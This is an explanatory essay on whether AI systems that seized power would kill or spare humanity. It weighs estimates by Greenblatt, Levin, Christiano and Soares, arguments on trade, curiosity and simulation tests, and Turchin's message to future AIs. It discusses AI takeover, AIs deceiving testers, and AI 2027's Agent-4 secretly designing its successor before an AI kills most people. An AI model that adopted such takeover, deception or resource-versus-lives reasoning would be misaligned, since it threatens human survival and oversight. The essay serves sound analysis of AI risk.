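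One commenter suggests that a rogue AI might start a nuclear war, since nuclear weapons are more dangerous to people than to machines. Greenblatt doubts that such a war would kill most of humanity. He guesses that the explosions themselves would kill fewer than a billion people, and that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of the population in total. The war would also destroy power stations and factories that the AI needed, unless it already had enough of its own in safe places.

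### How many people might die

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 percent of the people alive would die in expectation, and humanity would have about a 25 percent chance of going extinct. He defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than deals with humans that the AIs largely keep. He also counts people as dead if the AI uploads them, or changes them beyond recognition, in a way they would not accept even on reflection.

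Industrial growth accounts for the largest part of his estimate. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a very small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody else, such as aliens, rewarded them for it. He also gives a 20 percent chance that a very small motive would not be enough. Together, these imply a chance of about 70 percent that such a motive exists and is enough:

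0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

Greenblatt then adjusts for perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AIs would care enough to give up more than a thousandth of their resources, and for the possibility that some AIs would not want to expand quickly at all. He arrives at a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

He adds a 4 percent chance that AIs cause extinction because they actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and a 5 percent chance that the takeover itself does so. The total is 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die:

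0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and warns that the subject is very speculative. He became more pessimistic in the comments, where he gives about a 35 percent chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity, and about a 25 percent chance of something effectively like extinction. He also estimates the possible motives separately. He gives a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough to give up at least one ten-billionth of their resources. He gives a 75 percent chance that outsiders would offer them enough in return, if the AIs cared about such offers and nobody offered more for something else.

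If these two chances were independent, at least one motive would exist 84 percent of the time, close to the 85 percent Greenblatt started with. But he agrees that they are correlated, since evidence that minds rarely care about one another would count against both. His figures therefore seem to support an overall chance below 85 percent. In another comment, he gives a different chance of slight kindness, roughly 50 percent.

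### Objections to these estimates

A reader who accepts the structure of Greenblatt's argument gives no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would have any motive to keep people alive. If the midpoint, 12.5 percent, replaces Greenblatt's 85 percent, the same method gives only a 10 percent chance that a very small motive exists and is enough to keep people alive. The reader's number is no better supported than Greenblatt's, but the result depends heavily on this one guess.

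The reader's example of a slightly caring AI also shows that the word "slight" can mislead. This AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it uses, so killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. The reader thinks it would slow its growth to avoid this, but if its goal is linear, it would accept a delay of at most about 23 minutes, because a year's delay loses it at least 180 billion stars. It would accept a month's delay only if it valued each person about as much as two stars.

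A commenter on Greenblatt's notes similarly objects, in general terms, that an AI that would rather have people than nothing might still prefer an extra galaxy to people. Greenblatt replies that by a very small motive he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of everything, however much that turns out to be, rather than a preference of that kind. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

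His reply makes the argument consistent, but it also makes the 85 percent harder to accept. Giving up billions of stars for eight billion people is a small sacrifice only as a share of what the AI owns. An agent with satiable goals or a rule against killing might do it readily, but one that only adds up the value of everything in the universe would have to care about people a great deal.

Another commenter reasons in absolute terms. If a person needs 100 times their own weight in supporting matter, the AI could turn that matter into computers that would do as much work in one second as all present computers could do in three billion years. The commenter concludes that an AI would not keep people in physical form. Yet the supporting matter for everyone comes to about 64 billion tonnes, or one part in five billion of Mercury's mass. Whether the AI sees this as a large sacrifice depends on whether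 it considers the total or the share.

Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, doubts that a superintelligence would kill around half of humanity. Levin gives a 29 percent chance that it would cause extinction or leave a tiny group of survivors in something like a zoo, a 63 percent chance that it would kill fewer than 1 percent of people, and an 8 percent chance of anything in between. These figures include worlds in which no AI takes over. If an AI does take over, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die.

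Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. If they learned that the oceans were about to boil, they would do anything they could to stop it. Either they would succeed early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Levin also argues that hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths rise very quickly. Similarly, most aeroplane accidents kill nobody, but roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

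Resistance is a serious problem for the estimate of a month's delay, which seems to assume that people would go into the shelters or could not stop the AI from putting them there. It matters much less if the AI already controls weapons and communications. The comparison with aeroplanes is weaker, because nobody chooses the speed of a crash to save a particular number of passengers. An AI that wanted people to survive could aim for that, even if it let many others die to save time.

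Levin also questions whether a rogue AI would compare human lives with galaxies at all. Levin says that present systems usually defy people when they slip into a confused or malicious persona, and that a more powerful system might do the same. If so, an AI might kill people even when it had nothing to gain. This is a fair reason not to rely on estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing people, although a system too confused to follow its own interests might also find it harder to take over the world.

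### When the cost stops being tiny

Yudkowsky, Soares and Greenblatt all expect that if AIs held all power and had no motive to keep people alive, the AIs would let people die. They also agree that sparing people would usually take a tiny share of a patient AI's resources. They disagree about how likely AIs are to have such a motive, and whether it would lead the AIs to give people what they want. Soares has acknowledged that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but he expects it would replace humans with a version it liked better.

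An impatient AI would lose much more by waiting. If results lose 1 percent of their value with each year of delay, a month's wait loses about one part in 1,200 of that value, more than 50 million times as much as a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt notes that impatience would also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would gain less from distant galaxies and might prefer a deal with humans now.

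An AI might also have too many small priorities. If it cared about a billion other things as much as it did about people, giving each a billionth of its resources would leave nothing for its main goals. It might care about other animals, for example, and protecting every ecosystem would be harder than moving people into shelters. Another problem, which Greenblatt mentions, is that people and organisations rarely get around to things they care about only very slightly. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, but he doesn't rule out that it would never build the shelters.

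An AI could lose the most by leaving humanity alone if it had competitors. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their strength. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its rival becomes twice as strong as it is, and its share falls from a half to a third. It loses a third of what it would have owned, compared with one part in 66 billion if it had no rival. Even a one-day pause would reduce what it eventually owns by more than 1 percent.

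The critic who estimated how much it would take to guard people thinks conflict of this kind is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects it to matter less, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead before a long struggle over resources began. *On Eating the Sun*, another LessWrong post, argues that competition would also give AIs a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines quickly, although the strongest competitors might eventually coordinate. If both AIs in the example paused for the same month, neither would fall behind, and each would again lose only about one part in 66 billion. But they would have to agree early enough, and each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

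## Whether humans would be useful or interesting to AI systems

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if they were more useful alive than dead. They wouldn't have to be very useful, because a patient AI without rivals would lose little by sparing them. In *Message to Any Future AI*, the futurist Turchin (2021) gives around 40 arguments of this kind. He addresses them to the AI itself because he expects any AI trying to improve itself to read what people have written about AI. He thinks publishing the message raised humanity's chance of survival by roughly 1 percent.

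Turchin compares the value of keeping people alive with the value of their atoms. But an AI might also be able to get whatever it wanted from people using less matter, by keeping only a record of humanity or a small group of living people. By his figures, the record would fit into a few milligrams of advanced computing material. The small group would need a space station of several thousand tonnes, about a trillion times as much matter as the record. Keeping everyone would take about 100 billion tonnes, about 20 million times as much as the small group.

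The record he has in mind would hold little detail about each person. Eight exabytes would allow a gigabyte per person, which is enough for a genome but far too little for a map of a brain. Even with a million times as much data, the record would weigh only a few kilograms. An AI that owned the solar system would easily have the resources to keep everyone, but it would have no reason to if a record or a few specimens served it just as well.

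### Labour and trade

An AI that had recently escaped human control would probably need people to run power stations and chip factories. Turchin suggests that it might also use them later for work such as sorting rubbish, because human bodies repair themselves, reproduce and do complex computation on little energy. He concedes that nanotechnology could do the same work more efficiently.

Some people hope that trade would protect humans even from an AI that was better at everything. They rely on the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous. Yudkowsky illustrates it in his essay for MIRI with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

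| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, and works fewer hours than it would without trade. Trade helps because Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make a hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both countries gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog.

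Yudkowsky accepts the law but points out that the arithmetic assumes the workers survive. Suppose a Sylvanian needs food worth three buns for every hour of work. In an hour he makes one hot dog, for which Freedonia will never pay more than 2.25 buns. He starves even though he is better off trading than not trading.

The gains from trade can also become too small to justify trading. If Freedonia became 1,000 times faster at making both goods, the range of possible prices would stay the same, but trade would save it only 3.6 seconds of work instead of an hour. It would stop trading if arranging the exchange took longer than 3.6 seconds.

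Freedonia might also want Sylvania's land. In the original example, trade saves Freedonia one hour, in which it could make fewer than two hot dogs. If taking the land would let Freedonia make two more hot dogs without extra work, and Sylvania could not fight back, Freedonia would gain more by taking the land than by trading. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who did not necessarily gain more from Native Americans' labour than from their land.

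How much an AI would pay for human work also depends on what else could do it. Yudkowsky writes that Bernard Arnault would pay $77 for an Oreo cookie only if he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. If an AI could build as many machines as it liked that did a person's job on ten watts, a tenth of what a human body uses, it would pay the person no more than the price of that power plus a small share of the machine's cost.

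While machines are scarce, people could earn much more than this, because an AI would rather use its machines for whatever they do best and leave other work to humans. Comparative advantage could therefore protect people for as long as chips and robots remained hard to make, which might be years. An AI that needed workers during that time would need many living people and the farms and hospitals that support them.

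Horses had a similar period of protection. After engines arrived, a horse could still pull a cart, and its owner could have used it for light work while a truck did the heavy work. Comparative advantage still applied, but for many owners a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of its feed. In Yudkowsky's example, the horses were sent to the glue factory.

People have an advantage over horses because they own things. A horse that owned its pasture could have rented it to a farmer with a tractor and lived on the rent. People who owned land or shares in AI companies could live well without working. But ownership protects them only if AIs respect human property, and an AI that could simply take the land would need some other reason to pay rent.

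IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) describes a December interview in which Musk questioned whether a digital superintelligence would be resilient enough to remain reliable. He argued that humans, who cope well with conditions on Earth, could also be useful as a backup if digital systems proved vulnerable.

This argument favours living people, because a record is no help if nothing is left that can read it. They would need the skills to rebuild an industrial civilisation, so a few specimens would not be enough. But the AI would want a backup that restored it and its goals, and people who had survived its collapse might prefer to build something else, or nothing. Simple, shielded machines buried in different places with copies of the AI seem safer. People would be a better backup only against a failure that could affect every kind of machine the AI knew how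 to build.

### Musk's argument from curiosity

When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he proposed to make its AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He expected such an AI to be good for people because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

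Musk still held this view in 2026. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, and that people are at least more interesting than rocks. He added that these were only probabilities, and that he didn't expect people to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves. In an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded in August and released in October, he said that a curious AI might prefer humanity to keep developing and to spread to other planets, according to HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*.

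Musk's AI would have knowledge as a final goal and people as a means to it, so people would have to compete with everything else the AI could study or build. Patel objected on these grounds, saying that people are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that getting rid of humanity would yield only a minuscule number of extra robots, all much the same, and that the AI would lose the information associated with humanity.

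This is a sensible argument about the value of additional resources. Humans use so little that an AI with billions of galaxies could support them by making one fewer batch of identical robots, a loss it would barely notice. But Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why an AI that valued variety would not make its robots different from one another. He also objects that Musk switches between understanding the universe and watching interesting things happen in it as the AI's goal. If an AI only wanted to know where humanity was going, the easiest future to predict would be one in which humanity stopped developing.

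Yudkowsky and Soares make the more general objection in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They doubt that a superintelligence would need anything like curiosity, since a chess program wins without the determination that human players need. Even if it did find things interesting, they argue, it could almost certainly do something more interesting with the matter and energy people use, such as building other minds to study.

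Engineers might deliberately give an AI a drive to learn, as Schmidhuber recommends, so the first objection isn't decisive. The second objection seems right about an AI that always chooses the most interesting use of its resources. An AI that wanted some of everything might still spend some resources on learning about humans, because they are the only known example of a technological civilisation that evolved without a designer, but whether it kept them alive would depend on how it preferred to learn.

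The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Alexander suggests that it might also find intact societies an inefficient way to study people. It could instead dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then simulate humans in any situation. If crude simulations taught it enough, the simulated people might be as simple as the citizens in the computer game SimCity.

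He also doubts that a curious AI would be interested in what people value about themselves. He jokes that if fingerprints turned out to be our most complex and unpredictable feature, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone on sludge. Nobody has shown that what people find interesting about themselves is also what an AI would learn most from.

Musk's comparison with chimpanzees has similar problems. When Patel pointed out that people try to understand the universe without expanding the territory of chimpanzees, Musk answered that people could have exterminated them but had set up protected areas instead. In the Isaacson interview, as translated in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said an AI would treat people much like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. But reserves exist partly because some people care about chimpanzees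 for their own sake, and chimpanzees need that protection because other people wanted their forests. Curiosity alone might require only a much smaller population, or one kept in a laboratory.

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI curious in the intended way. If xAI rewarded an AI for every curious-seeming action, the AI might search for lost Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons, while its actual goal was to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that goal most easily by emptying the solar system. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would make the world harder to understand.

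He adds that an AI might define interest as complexity and replace people with random noise, which is more complex. Schmidhuber's curious agent would find noise boring, but it might replace people with puzzles of its own making.

Alexander recommends building an AI that follows orders instead. Its owner could tell it to be as curious as possible, then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. If curiosity were the AI's own final goal, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. This seems a good reason to prefer obedience while developers are still learning, though it would not reassure anyone who expected the owner to give bad orders.

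### What remains to learn about people

Schmidhuber has said that AI scientists will be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation. He also told BCG that AIs will give people about as much attention as people give ants. His theory of curiosity can reconcile the two forecasts, because AIs might study humanity intensely at first and hardly at all once they had run out of patterns to discover.

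How soon an AI would lose interest in humans depends on what it wanted to know. Suppose it wanted to find every trait that occurs in at least one person in a million, and recorded people at random. The chance of missing any one trait of that rarity would fall quickly as it recorded more people.

| People recorded | Share of humanity | Chance of missing the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01% | 37% |
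| 5 million | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| 10 million | 0.13% | 0.005% |
| 20 million | 0.25% | 2 in a billion |

Studying a second ten million people would reduce the chance of missing the trait by less than 0.005 percentage points. An AI that wanted to know what humans are like in general would therefore learn nearly all of this from a small fraction of humanity, and it wouldn't need to keep those people alive once it had thorough records.

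Each person also has memories and knowledge that nobody else has. Turchin argues that this makes everyone worth preserving, because an AI could hardly reconstruct the information once it was gone. But this is a reason to record everyone once. After that, a living person provides new information only by doing or experiencing something new.

Living people would keep making history that no record of the past could contain. Schmidhuber dates the start of civilisation to about 13,000 years ago. If an AI's interest in human history were logarithmic, each doubling of its length would be worth the same, and a further year would be worth roughly 80 times less a million years from now than it is today. This assumes that later years would be about as eventful as earlier ones. Musk hopes that humanity will spread to other planets, which might give an AI far more to watch.

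An AI could also study human societies by simulating them. Watching living people would show it only one course of events, in real time. With good enough records, it could start thousands of simulated societies from the same point, change one thing in each and run them much faster. To capture the details that mattered, the simulations might need to be so detailed that the people in them could be conscious. Alexander thinks the AI wouldn't care whether they were. If they were conscious, a kind of human life would continue, but in conditions the AI had chosen for its experiments.

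Living people would be hardest to replace before an AI had recorded what they know. Scanning eight billion brains would probably take technology that a new AI lacked, and until it had scanned them, killing people would destroy the only copy of their knowledge. Turchin therefore urges a young AI to do nothing irreversible, since it might later discover a use for people that it can't yet imagine. The advice is sound, but an AI could follow it by freezing or chemically preserving brains and scanning them later. In one heading of his message, Turchin even asks the AI to "Kill us in reversible way". His argument from unknown uses therefore offers little protection to people who want to stay alive.

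He nevertheless calls it safe to say that people are worth at least 1 percent of all the resources available to any future AI. For an AI that could reach 20 billion galaxies, that would be 200 million. He gives no calculation for this figure and supports it mainly by arguing that people have many uses, which are hard to measure. That uncertainty is a much stronger reason to keep a record weighing a few kilograms than to keep people alive.

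### Aliens

A paperclip maximiser has no interest in people for their own sake, but it might study them to predict what it will meet in space. Turchin argues that it would simulate human history to learn how likely a civilisation is to produce AI, and what kinds of AI other civilisations produce. An alien superintelligence might be the most dangerous thing it ever encountered, so even slightly better predictions could be very valuable.

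Human history is the best evidence a superintelligent AI would have about how biological life leads to AI, but most of the relevant history would already be over. People who lived under a superintelligence would provide poor evidence about civilisations that had not yet built one. Human history is also only a single example, so to learn how much civilisations vary, the AI would do better to simulate different species on different planets. It would want excellent records of humanity for this purpose, and perhaps a few living people to check its simulations against, but a whole living population would add little.

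Humans might also be useful to an AI for trade with aliens. Turchin suggests that an AI might keep people so that it could trade information about them with alien AIs or sell them to a benevolent one. Yudkowsky and Soares regard something like this as the most plausible way for people to go on living after a superintelligence takes over. In their version, the AI keeps records of humanity and sells a copy to distant aliens, who run digital humans for their own purposes. They add that these digital humans could then debate whether everyone had really died.

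In this story the AI sells data, so it does not need to keep anyone alive. Records are also easier to preserve than living people for the hundreds of millions of years that might pass before the AI met a buyer. Living people would be worth more only to a buyer who wanted the original population to have survived without interruption, perhaps because it cared about them or had promised to protect species like them. Greenblatt's 75 percent estimate that outsiders would offer enough to save people seems to require buyers of this kind.

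Such a buyer would need to know what had happened, because the AI could kill everyone, recreate them shortly before the meeting and claim that they had been alive all along. A superintelligent buyer might detect the fraud from physical traces, or by working out how an AI of that design would have behaved. If the AI expected this, it would have a reason to keep the original people alive. The argument depends on whether buyers exist, what they want and how well they can check, and a new AI would have little evidence about any of these.

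### The possibility of a test

Turchin also argues that the AI might be in a simulation that tests how it treats people. He starts from Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that if advanced civilisations run enough simulations of their past, most minds in situations like ours are simulated. Turchin thinks these civilisations would be especially likely to simulate the creation of the first AI, so an AI in that situation should take seriously the possibility that its world is simulated.

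Turchin gives two main reasons why somebody might run such tests. AIs that design their own successors would want to check how a successor treats its creators. A benevolent AI might also run them to protect people elsewhere. He takes this idea from Rolf Nelson, who publicly promised in 2007 that if humans ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A hostile AI that knew about the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't one of the simulated ones.

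Turchin gives a 50 percent chance that the AI is in a simulation, a 10 percent chance that such a simulation tests its behaviour, and a 10 percent chance that such a test is mainly about how it treats its creators:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

He concludes that the AI should be willing to give up 0.5 percent of its resources to avoid failing the test. Looking after humanity would take less than a millionth of them, so by his reckoning the AI would gain at least 5,000 times what it gave up. This is his strongest argument for keeping people alive, because a tester could demand that they survive and live well.

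His calculation assumes that the AI would mind being switched off in a simulation. Donald Hobson, commenting on an early version of the message, objected that an AI that values only the real world would ignore this threat and act as if its world were real. If it is in a simulation, it can't make any real paperclips whatever it does, so it loses nothing when somebody ends the simulation. Zvi similarly advises people who suspect they are in a simulation to act as if they aren't, arguing that most of the value of their decisions lies in the worlds that are not simulated.

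A tester could answer Hobson by offering real rewards. Suppose the AI puts a 50 percent chance on being in the real world and a 0.5 percent chance on being in a test, and would lose one part in 66 billion of the reachable universe by sheltering people. It would break even if a tester gave its goals 100 times as much in the real universe:

0.5 × (1 ÷ 66 billion) = 0.005 × (100 ÷ 66 billion)

This comes to about 30 galaxies full of paperclips. A benevolent superintelligence with billions of galaxies could easily provide that many, but the AI would have to believe that such a superintelligence existed and would do so.

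The AI would also have to consider that a tester might reward efficient use of resources and penalise sentimentality. Turchin replies that the possibilities are not symmetrical, because an AI can spare people now and kill them later, but it can't undo killing them. This favours waiting if the AI knows nothing about the tester. But it is almost as strong an argument for keeping only records and frozen brains, unless the tester cares what happens to people in the meantime.

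Turchin's account of a good test raises a further difficulty. He says a tester would keep the evidence of a simulation weak, because only kindness that expects no reward shows what an AI is like. But an AI that spared people because it had read his message would be expecting a reward, or at least hoping to avoid punishment. The AI would fail if the tester could read its motives, and if it passed because the tester could see only its behaviour, the test would do little to distinguish benevolent AIs from cautious ones.

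Turchin's other reply to Hobson, which doesn't involve a simulation, is that real aliens, or another AI on Earth, might one day learn how the AI had treated its creators and refuse to trust it if it had killed them. He compares the AI to the hitchhiker in an example from Parfit, who is stranded in the desert. A driver will take the hitchhiker to town only if the driver expects payment on arrival, when the hitchhiker could leave without paying. People created the AI, and Turchin thinks it should be kind to them in return.

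In Parfit's example, however, the driver can tell whether the hitchhiker will pay and leaves behind anyone who won't. People can't yet predict so reliably what an AI will do once it no longer needs them, and they have plenty of reasons to build one anyway, so they could still build one that would never reciprocate. The argument from reputation is more promising, since future partners might well prefer an AI that keeps its agreements. But they would probably care most about how it treats agents as strong as themselves, and they might learn little about that from how it treated people who had no power over it.

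## Caring about humans for their own sake, slightly or obsessively

An AI that values people only for what they provide can usually get the same thing from records, specimens or machines. It would have no substitute for people if one of its final goals was for existing people to get what they want. Even a very weak goal of this kind might be enough for a patient AI without rivals to spare them, because it would lose so little by doing so.

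Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the practice of training language models on human feedback, thinks AIs may well have such a goal. Soares doubts it, and the two argued about it at length in the comments on Soares's essays.

### Christiano's case for slight kindness

Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring at least a little whether the weak agents that actually exist get what they want. Someone who is kind to cows, for example, wants the actual cows to get what they want, and avoids helping them in ways they would find perverse if they understood. Someone who only admires how cows look is not kind to them in this sense, because he might prefer a more beautiful cow-shaped object.

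Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would give up to be kind. One trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100. He points out that people give up far more than that for many reasons, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protect weak agents.

Greenblatt estimates that a billionth of the reachable universe would be more than enough to preserve Earth's environment, but that a trillionth might be enough only for uploads. Christiano accepts that this difference matters, and says he doesn't think people would have to die if the share were a billionth.

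His main evidence that AIs might be this kind is that humans are. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that kindness is a fluke, found in one in 1,000 types of intelligent mind, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is common, found in half of them. After learning that humans are kind, this person should be about 98 percent sure that kindness is common, and should think the next type of mind has about a 49 percent chance of being kind.

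One objection is that humans are asking whether other minds share a trait that humans happen to have. Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake with art, since people wonder whether AIs would like art only because people like it. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it, so the question doesn't depend on the traits humans happen to have.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats humans and AIs as draws from the same pool of minds. Soares expects evolved minds to have more in common with one another than with AIs made by machine learning. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents. For example, early humans had to trade favours, were not clever enough to keep exact track of kinship and debts, and used their own feelings to predict what others would do. An alien species might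 share some of this history, but an AI would share almost none.

Christiano replies that if so many accidents can produce kindness, kindness can't be very strange, and that accidents shape AIs too. They learn to imitate humans, many of whom are kind. They work among people who expect them to seem kind, and training rewards them for doing what people like. This seems a good reply to anyone who puts the chance of kindness near zero, but a weaker reason to expect kindness, because human writing also contains a great deal of cruelty, and an AI can learn to act kindly without caring about anyone. Experiments can measure the preferences that current language models express, but more training could change those preferences.

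Christiano finds one counterargument compelling. Evolution made humans kind while they were still fairly stupid, and might have made them less kind if it had kept shaping them as they became smarter. Developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more intelligent, so kindness might disappear if it lowered their scores. He thinks this would happen only if kindness was a real handicap in training, and a willingness to give up a billionth of the universe would hardly ever affect a score.

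### A narrow target

Soares accepts that if an AI gave even a trillionth of its resources to fulfilling people's preferences in precisely the right way, the people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans. But he rejects the inference that such an AI would give people what they want.

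He doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He writes that he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if he could instead use the money to help the fish become creatures that understand friendship. Similarly, an AI would refuse to spend even a tiny share of its resources on satisfying human preferences if it had a slightly better use for them.

Even an AI that wanted to satisfy people's preferences would have to decide which ones count. If it granted every wish, only the most careful people might still be alive and well afterwards. It would also have to decide whether a baby wants to grow up, and whether to let a teenager commit permanently to a foolish philosophy. Soares worries most about people who agree to each of a long series of changes and end up as something they would have refused to become at the start.

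Christiano answers that ordinary people who tried to help some creatures, and found that the creatures hated it, would try something else. An AI, he argues, would only have to notice that people don't want to die and leave them some say over their own lives, without working out what they would want after ideal reflection. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, suggests that the simplest form of kindness is not to interfere at all, which would mean giving people a place of their own and leaving them alone there.

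One commenter objects that kindness would use far more of an AI's computing power than of its sunlight, because the presence of people would complicate all its plans, much as extra terms make an equation harder to solve. Non-interference would also help with this objection. An AI that kept its factories away from Earth could leave people out of most of its calculations, though it would still have to guard them.

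Christiano seems right that getting an AI not to kill people who object to dying is much easier than getting it to do what is best for them. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing people alive but alter them to suit its own taste. This brings him closer to Christiano only on whether people survive, since a person altered beyond recognition may not consider that much better than death.

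### Stronger preferences and rivals

An AI that cared slightly about humans would spare them only if it had no stronger reason to harm them. Humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to protecting animals, but one of Christiano's critics points out that they devote far more to raising animals for meat, cheese and eggs.

An AI would have much less use for people than people have for chickens, but it might have a use for Earth. Christiano mentions that it might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. However wealthy the AI was, it would still have to choose how to use Earth, because there is only one. Suppose it values people living on Earth at two billionths of everything it owns, people living in a space habitat at one and a half billionths, and a monument covering the planet where it was created at one billionth. If it leaves people where they are, it gets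 two billionths. If it moves them and builds the monument, it gets two and a half billionths, minus the value of the resources the habitat uses. People would survive but lose their planet, and they would die if the AI cared less about them than about the resources in the habitat.

Christiano argues that AIs with many jumbled preferences have more chances to be kind. But they also have more chances to want something else from people or from Earth. One commenter asks why an AI that was slightly kind would not also slightly enjoy watching its enemies suffer or having power over others, since people have these tastes too. The commenter might rather die than live with an AI that had all these desires. Christiano thinks AIs face much less pressure towards spite than humans did, because spite would not help an AI in training. The commenter suggests that training AIs to compete with one another,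 or to have a sense of justice, might produce spite anyway.

Even if kindness outweighed an AI's other preferences, people would not regain control of the future. Christiano calls an AI takeover an irreversible step that should be strongly avoided, and gives it about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. He considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die. If pausing for one day would lose an AI 1 percent of what it would eventually own, an AI willing to give up only a billionth would not pause, because the loss would be ten million times more than it would accept.

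### How an AI might become fixated on people

Companies train language models partly by having people, or other models that imitate people's judgments, score their answers. Training then strengthens whatever led to high scores. This might produce an AI that wants the people it serves to be better off, or one that wants approval from anyone or anything. Developers would find these AIs hard to tell apart during training, when ordinary people are the main source of approval. The two AIs would behave very differently once they could build something else to give approval.

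AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how companies might create superintelligence within a few years, describes an early stage of this process. Training gives its fictional AIs several "drives", including understanding their tasks clearly and self-presentation, a tendency to frame their results in the best possible light. An AI that needs people to admire its results already has a goal that involves people, although nobody intended it.

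Even a desire for approval that starts out weak could lead to obsession. If approval were an AI's only linear goal, meaning the only one where each further gain mattered as much as the last, the AI would eventually devote nearly everything to it. An AI that wanted only enough approval to feel secure would stop early. The danger therefore depends on whether the desire for approval levels off, which developers can hardly observe while an AI has few resources.

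### Why substitutes would be cheaper than people

Suppose an AI wants as many hours of humanlike approval as possible. A person's body runs on 100 watts, or 2,400 watt-hours a day, so a person who approves of the AI for one hour a day uses 2,400 watt-hours per hour of approval. A creature with the same body that approved throughout a 16-hour day would use only 150, and a brain that never slept and did nothing but approve would use about 20. The AI could get 120 times as much approval from such brains as from people for the same energy, and perhaps far more from software. If it valued every additional hour of approval equally, it would therefore keep no ordinary people.

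Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument about goals in general in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page from If Anyone Builds It. They imagine an AI that loves symmetry. People are roughly symmetrical and make many symmetrical objects, such as wheels, but the AI could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically. Even if its idea of symmetry somehow favoured humans, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the clones using as few resources as possible.

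Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with what farmers have done to chickens. Farmers still keep enormous numbers of chickens because nobody has yet found a more efficient way to make eggs, but many of the birds live in terrible conditions. Breeders have also produced some chickens with breasts so large that they cannot walk. Laws and campaigns that improve chickens' lives exist because some people care about the birds as well as the eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would keep people alive and well only if it cared about them directly.

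AI 2027 describes what might happen if an AI cared about something similar to humans. In one of its two endings, an AI called Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to make the world safe for Agent-4. The successor later makes a deal with a rival Chinese AI, and in 2030 the AI they build together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. By 2035, data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. There are also bioengineered creatures, which resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves. They sit in something like offices, reading reports on the AI's progress and "excitedly approving of everything".

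The scenario is a story, one of many possible paths explored, and provides no evidence that any AI would do this. But the creatures are a plausible result of a drive for self-presentation, since they admire the AI's work more reliably than people would. Agent-4 is not obsessed with them by the definition used here, because most of its resources seem to go to research. If its drive for approval had no limit, the offices would spread to other planets too.

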